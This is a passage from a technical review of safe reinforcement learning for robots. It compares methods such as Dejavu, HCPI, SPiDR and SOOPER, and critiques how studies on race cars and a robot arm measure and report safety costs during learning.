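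The third method, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), dates from 2015 and is the most similar to Dejavu. It also reweights logged data and deploys a candidate only if a confidence limit passes a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes the same kind of guarantee for recommendation systems, where the user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable probability that the policy falls below it. HCPI fixes the amount of data for each test in advance, and its guarantee applies to each test separately, so the chance of an unsafe deployment grows with the number of tests.

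CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget. The other three methods stayed safe, and Dejavu earned the most reward of the three. HCPI hardly improved on the starting policy. Its confidence limit may not be the only reason, because its candidates came from a single learning step on 64 logged runs, whereas each Dejavu candidate was trained for 4.1 million steps in simulation.

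SPiDR used no production data in the comparison, while Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million steps on HalfCheetahVelocity. SPiDR's total excludes the tuning of its penalty, when Tangri and Calliess tried each of four or five values in three production environments. Dejavu used the same clipping level and penalty for straying from the baseline in all three environments.

The weights did reach the cap on all three tasks, so the formal guarantee did not strictly apply to any of them. The average retained mass was 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake. If it had been 0.80 at every step on HalfCheetahVelocity, clipping could have hidden a cost of up to 20, four times the budget. The true limit is probably lower, because clipping removes less weight from the early steps, which count most after discounting. Tangri and Calliess also measured the cost of every deployed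 policy in separate production runs, which would have revealed a large hidden cost.

IcyLake runs last 100 steps, for which the printed formula gives an allowance of 36.6. With a budget of 1.4, no candidate could pass. The experiment may have treated the cost after step 100 as zero, but the paper doesn't explain this.

Twenty training runs are also too few to confirm a 10% limit. Even if none of the 20 had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

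### What the test would need on a robot

To compute the ratios, the engineer needs the probability that each policy assigns to each logged action. The baseline therefore has to choose its actions at random from a known distribution. Many robots run the average action instead because it gives smoother motion, and their logs can't be used to compute the ratios. If a safety layer changes the commands, the engineer has to account for those changes when calculating the probabilities.

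Long runs are a bigger problem. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the baseline to take each logged action, the weight passes the cap of 2.72 after 21 steps, which is less than half a second at 50 Hz, and reaches about 130 after 100 steps.

Ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but the weights can still be very uneven for a robot with many joints. Suppose a Go1 policy draws each joint command from a normal distribution, and the candidate's average command differs from the baseline's by a tenth of a standard deviation at all 12 joints. After 100 steps, half of the runs have a weight below 0.0025, and a few runs have nearly all of the total weight. Clipping the weights at 2.72 would reduce their average from 1 to about 0.13. If the weights are unrelated to the costs, the test would include only about 13% of the candidate's cost at that step.

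Candidates therefore have to stay very close to the baseline. Dejavu encourages this by penalising differences from the baseline during training, so a large improvement has to come as a series of small updates. The logs contain little information about manoeuvres that the baseline rarely makes, so the test can't approve a completely new way of walking.

Even a candidate close to the baseline can take a lot of data. Ignoring the small allowance for unfinished runs, Tangri and Calliess's analysis implies that the average number of runs needed to pass is at least

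2 · ln(1/α) · (R − d)/(d − C),

where α is the test's share of the error allowance, R is the highest possible weighted cost of a run, d is the budget and C is the candidate's true cost. With the HalfCheetahVelocity settings, R is 272, d is 5 and α is 0.01875 for the first test. A candidate with a true cost of 1 needs at least 530 runs on average, or about three hours at 50 Hz. A candidate with a cost of 4 needs at least 2,100, twice the number that the experiment allowed for one test.

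The full budget of 10 million steps would take about 56 hours at 50 Hz. That is a lot of laboratory time, but a robot working eight hours a day would collect that much data in a week of normal operation. Collecting it adds no new risk, since the baseline is already doing its job safely.

The runs must also be independent, with starting states drawn the same way each time, and the robot's dynamics must not change. Normal operation may break these assumptions. A delivery robot that drives all day has no clear resets. Its tyres also wear, so logs from early in the week may underestimate the candidate policy's cost on worn tyres. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge both limitations and leave them for future work.

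### Dejavu and SPiDR

SPiDR's guarantee depends on assumptions about how close the training simulators are to the robot, and the engineer can't confirm those assumptions in simulation. But the guarantee is available before the robot has moved, when there are no logs to reweight.

Dejavu's guarantee applies to one policy on one robot, however inaccurate the simulator is. It also depends on assumptions, but these are about the logged runs, and engineers can check some of them, for instance by calculating the retained mass. Engineers can't use Dejavu for the first policy on a new robot, because it needs a safe baseline. In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess certified the starting policy by running it in production, with 256 runs in two of the environments. Doing this on hardware would reintroduce the risk that the test is meant to avoid.

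Tangri and Calliess point out that Dejavu can test candidate policies from any training method, including SPiDR. Combining the two could make tuning SPiDR safer. An engineer could start with a very cautious policy, measure its cost directly, and use its logs to test a policy trained with a slightly smaller penalty, instead of trying each smaller penalty on the robot. The engineer would have to choose the sequence of penalties in advance, with steps small enough to keep the weights from growing too large.

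## Tracking cost while the robot keeps learning

Dejavu tests a frozen policy before the policy drives the robot. Some robots keep learning as they work, so their policy changes from one run to the next. The cost of the final policy then leaves out any harm done during learning. For example, Chisari and colleagues let a miniature race car learn for three hours on the real track, and it got worse before it improved. Its violations at the start and end don't show how long it spent near the walls in between.

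### Three measures of cost

A robot usually learns in episodes. In each one it runs from a start to an end, and a program then uses the new data to update the policy. If Cₙ is the cost of episode n and d is the budget, an engineer can report:

- **Cost in each episode:** the list C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on.
- **Total cost over all learning:** the sum of the list.
- **Episodes over budget:** the number of episodes with Cₙ > d.

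Here is an invented learning curve with a budget of 25 and no discounting:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 12 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 11 |

The last episode is well within budget, and so are seven of the ten. But the total is 300, more than the 250 that ten episodes exactly at the budget would add up to. A robot that never learns and has a cost of 26 in every episode would have a total of only 260, even though all ten of its episodes are over budget. The total matters more if damage builds up gradually, like wear on a gearbox. If harm occurs only in very bad episodes, the cost of each episode is more useful, especially the highest.

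The length of training also affects these figures. If the learning robot drives another 90 episodes at a cost of 11 each, its total cost rises to 1,290 and its share of episodes over budget falls from 30% to 3%, even though the damage from the three over-budget episodes is unchanged.

A safe policy can still go over budget in one episode, because the budget limits expected cost and a single episode's cost may be higher by chance. On hardware, each policy may drive only once before the next update, which is too little to estimate its expected cost. The count of episodes over budget therefore shows how often the robot exceeded the budget, but not how many policies were unsafe.

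Some simulation studies, such as *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, 2026), report the cost of collecting data separately from safety at test time.

### A switch that adds up cost

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that aims to keep the expected cost within budget in every episode of learning. SOOPER needs a cautious prior policy that earns less reward but already meets the budget. For their tests of transfer between simulators, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies with SPiDR.

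SOOPER also trains several neural networks on the robot's own runs to predict its next state. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. At each step, the program:

1. takes the action that the learning policy proposes
2. adds up the discounted cost so far in the episode
3. forecasts the discounted cost still to come if the robot takes this action and then follows the prior policy
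4. lets the robot take the action if the sum is below the budget, and otherwise uses the prior policy's action.

The forecast is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for the networks' disagreement at every predicted step. In symbols, the sum at step t is

Φ = Σ γᵏcₖ + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ),

where the first term covers the steps k before t, and Q is the pessimistic forecast for action aₜ in state sₜ, discounted from step t onwards. The formula on the project page omits the factor γᵗ. That version would hand over control sooner.

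Here is an invented run with a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99:

| Step | Discounted cost so far | Forecast Q | γᵗ | Sum Φ | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 12.0 | Learning policy |
| 50 | 4 | 20 | 0.605 | 16.1 | Learning policy |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 0.366 | 20.0 | Learning policy |
| 120 | 13 | 45 | 0.299 | 26.5 | Prior policy |
| 150 | 14 | 20 | 0.221 | 18.4 | Learning policy |

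At step 120, the learning policy proposes an action that would take the car close to an obstacle, and the sum exceeds the budget. If the forecast for the prior policy's action is 35, the sum with that action is 13 + 0.299 × 35 = 23.5, so the car can still finish within budget on average. The program repeats the check at every step, and the learning policy regains control once the car is clear of the obstacle.

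Between episodes, the policy trains on runs simulated by the networks. Each run ends as soon as the switch would hand over control, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch whenever it can earn more by staying in control. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. Data from those states reduces the disagreement and lowers the forecast, so the robot can explore further in later episodes.

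In a simulated test, SOOPER used the prior policy less and less as training went on. A version that did not end its simulated runs at the switch to the prior policy still had high costs on the cart-pole and race car tasks.

Wendl and colleagues measured all the costs they report for SOOPER with the switch in place. Removing it after training would change the policy, so the reported costs would not apply.

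### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. The proof assumes that:

- **The prior policy is safe on the real robot.** If it comes from a simulator, this is the same transfer problem as before, and SOOPER doesn't solve it.
- **The networks know how wrong they are.** The real robot's behaviour must lie within the predicted margin of error in every state.
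- **The dynamics and the cost change gradually, within known limits.** The race car's cost breaks this assumption, just as it does for SPiDR's bound.
- **Random disturbances are normally distributed and independent from step to step.** This one may matter less in practice. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within budget when random errors shifted each action by up to an eighth of its full range.

Even if all of this holds, a single episode can exceed the budget, because the forecast is an average. A gust or a slip can put the car in a state from which even the prior policy will exceed the budget.

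Discounting also gives little weight to costs late in a long run. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, everything after step 500 adds at most 0.66 to the discounted cost. Only the uncertainty penalty could then stop a robot that has used 20 units of its 25-unit budget from staying against an obstacle for the last 500 steps of a 1,000-step run. Wendl and colleagues report undiscounted costs in their experiments, which would reveal such behaviour. An engineer could also add a second check on the undiscounted sum.

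### Late and wrong cost readings

The switch depends on cost readings during the run, so an error in them can cause a collision before an engineer can correct it. Wendl and colleagues' car had delays in both its motion capture and its response to commands.

Suppose the readings arrive 0.1 seconds late, which is six steps at the car's 60 Hz. A 2 kg car at 3 m/s travels 0.3 m in that time, so it could cross an entire obstacle zone before the program receives the first cost. At 9 per step, the crossing adds 54 to the total cost, or about 20 after discounting if it happens just before step 100. If the recorded total at step 100 is 9, the true total is about 29, which is over the budget of 25. The forecast is also wrong, because it starts from where the car was six steps earlier.

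The program can allow for the delay by predicting the car's current position from its recent commands, then adding the predicted cost of the missing steps. Assuming the highest possible cost for each missing step would be simpler, but six steps at 9 each come to 54, more than twice the budget, so the prior policy would take over almost immediately in every run.

A constant error, such as the calibration fault that lowers the car's measured kinetic energy by 19%, is harder to notice. In the experiments, SOOPER learned the cost function from data, so the same fault would affect both the recorded cost and the forecast. The switch could then hold the measured collision cost at 25 while the true cost reached 31. Disagreement among the networks would not reveal the fault, because all of them would have learned from the same wrong costs.

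False alarms are less dangerous. They make the prior policy take over too soon, which costs reward and slows learning.

### SOOPER on the race car

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy in a simulator, then let SOOPER continue learning on the real car for about 100 iterations. They repeated this with five seeds. By the end, SOOPER earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout.

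A chart shows the mean costs with standard errors, but the text doesn't state the budget or the measured values. The chart supports the claim about average cost, but averages don't show how many episodes went over budget.

Wendl and colleagues also trained the car with CRPO, an algorithm with no safety guarantee during learning. They call CRPO an unsafe baseline on the project page for *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

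In a second hardware experiment, the prior policy was learned from 25,000 steps of real driving instead of in a simulator. The simulation-trained policy collected those steps in about ten minutes. SOOPER again improved the reward and met the budget with five seeds. The total cost of learning should include the cost incurred while collecting the driving data, even though this happened before the first episode.

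The simulated evidence is more detailed. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five tasks, estimated each policy's cost from 128 runs, and reported the highest estimate during training. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within budget on all five. The highest estimate is a strict measure because a single policy over budget counts as a failure, but it doesn't show how many policies went over.

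### Learning on a full-size race car

In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) transferred a simulation-trained model to a full-size driverless race car on an oval track. The model predicts the results of short sequences of actions, and a planner chooses the sequence with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. The method has no separate cost or budget. The researchers judged safety by how far the car went off the track, with a limit of 1 m.

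The experiment began with 11 minutes of real data from fixed manoeuvres, such as driving in circles, and a much larger amount of simulated data. The car then drove in four stages, and the model for each stage also learned from the real driving in any earlier stages.

| Stage | Real data beforehand | Successful runs | Largest distance off track, averaged over runs | Best valid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
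| 1 | 11 min | 3 of 8 | 1.53 m | none |
| 2 | 18 min | 5 of 8 | 0.30 m | 51.43 s |
| 3 | 39 min | 6 of 8 | 0.26 m | 50.18 s |
| 4 | 44 min | 8 of 8 | 0.32 m | 49.55 s |

The car improved a lot with little real driving. By the last stage, it was faster than a conventional controller, which took 52.47 seconds and went up to 0.87 m off the track. Only about 1% of the training data was real, and the simulated data was essential. When the team trained the car on real data alone, it drove erratically and they ended the test for safety.

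Ten of the 32 runs failed. A run could also count as a success without staying within the 1 m limit. The first stage had three successes but no valid time, because a valid time required the car to finish and stay within the limit. The averages for the later stages are well below 1 m, but individual runs could still have exceeded it. A chart shows the types of failure, but the text doesn't give the number of failures of each type or how often a person intervened.

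The eight successes in the last stage are encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. The model kept learning during each stage, so these were not repeated trials of one policy. Even if they had been, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%. Remonda and colleagues acknowledge that the car can still break its safety limits while it adapts. They tested it on only one track and surface.

### Miles per incident

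In their simulated tests, Remonda and colleagues counted an incident whenever the car left the track or stalled at low speed, then divided the total distance by the number of incidents. On the Silverstone circuit, the car averaged 68.8 miles per incident with the best version of their method, compared with 32.1 with an earlier method that also learned from simulated data and then adapted.

Miles per incident is easy to understand, but it leaves out how bad each incident was. Suppose one 2 kg car touches a tyre every 10 miles at 0.5 m/s, and another touches one every 20 miles at 3 m/s. The second car has twice as many miles per incident, but if each contact lasts one step, its cumulative energy cost over 20 miles is 9, compared with 0.5 for the first car. A stall also counts as an incident, though it may do no harm.

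Miles per incident also depends on how runs end. In one comparison, removing the uncertainty penalty increased failures from 9 to 20 but cut miles per incident from 37.6 to 8.3, a proportionally much larger change. The car without the penalty covered about half the distance, because the simulator ends a run when the car leaves the track or stalls.

Averaging miles per incident across tests can mislead. The best version averaged 281.7 miles per incident over five tests, mostly because it reached 1,233 on the Indianapolis track. It is better to divide total miles by total incidents, which would give about 48 if the car had driven the same distance in each test.

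### A robot arm under a cost limit

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies adaptation on a KUKA iiwa robot arm. The arm had to use two joints to move its end to a target and hold it there. If either joint reached a safety limit, the run ended, and the cost was the arm's distance from the target times the time left. This makes the cost higher for an early failure, so a policy can't lower its cost by failing quickly.

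The policy first learned in simulation with widely varying motor behaviour and sensor noise, under an average cost limit of 0.12 per step. Josifovski and colleagues then adapted it to four targets in turn, with 100 runs per target, and cut the limit to a tenth. The algorithm updates the policy only to reduce cost when the cost is clearly above the limit, and only to increase reward when it is clearly below. It also discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in simulation, so that adapting to one target doesn't make the policy worse at the others.

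They compared four ways of adapting, with five seeds each. The two that optimized only reward sped up the arm until it overshot the target and hit its joint limits, and neither recovered. The reward may have contributed, because it is negative at every step until the run ends, so ending a run early avoids some of the penalty. The two versions with a cost limit stayed within the original limit on average and eventually met the stricter one.

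Protecting the old weights made the arm take longer to become safe on targets where the original policy was unsafe, which could raise the total cost during learning even if the final policy is better. Without protection, the arm adapted faster but did worse on the other targets.

Josifovski and colleagues also tried the protected version on a grasping task, with a one-time cost of 100 for a collision. After 100 real runs, average cost per step fell from 0.1 to zero (written as negative costs in their table, −0.1 and 0.0), and successful grasps rose from 20% to 60%. These results come from tests after adaptation, so they don't include collisions during the 100 runs. If each of the five seeds contributed one grasp, the improvement was from one success to three and could easily be due to chance.

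### Why the safety figures can't be ranked

All three studies report good safety results by the end of learning, but they count different things.

| | Wendl and colleagues | Remonda and colleagues | Josifovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Small race car | Full-size race car | Robot arm |
| What counts against safety | Energy in obstacle zones, leaving the arena | Distance off track, failed runs | Reaching joint limits, collisions |
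| Main measure | Cumulative cost per run | Metres, share of successful runs | Average cost per step |
| Limit | Budget on expected cost | 1 m off track | 0.12 per step, then a tenth of that |
| Response to danger | Prior policy takes over | Planner avoids uncertain actions | Run ends at a joint limit or collision |

A metre off the track, a joule of collision energy and a joint at its limit can't be converted to a common unit. Comparing each result with its own cost limit doesn't help either, because a lenient limit is easier to meet. The arm had zero cost and the race car succeeded eight times out of eight, but we can't tell from these results which method would cause less damage on the same robot.

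The methods also differed in how safe they were at the start. SOOPER had a prior policy that already met the budget, while the full-size car failed most of its first eight runs. A method that starts from an unsafe policy has more room to improve but causes more harm while it learns, so it can show a larger improvement despite a higher total cost.

A fair comparison would need the same robot, cost function, starting policy and driving time for each method. The log would have to include the cost of every episode, each intervention or switch to a backup policy, and any driving on the real robot before learning began.
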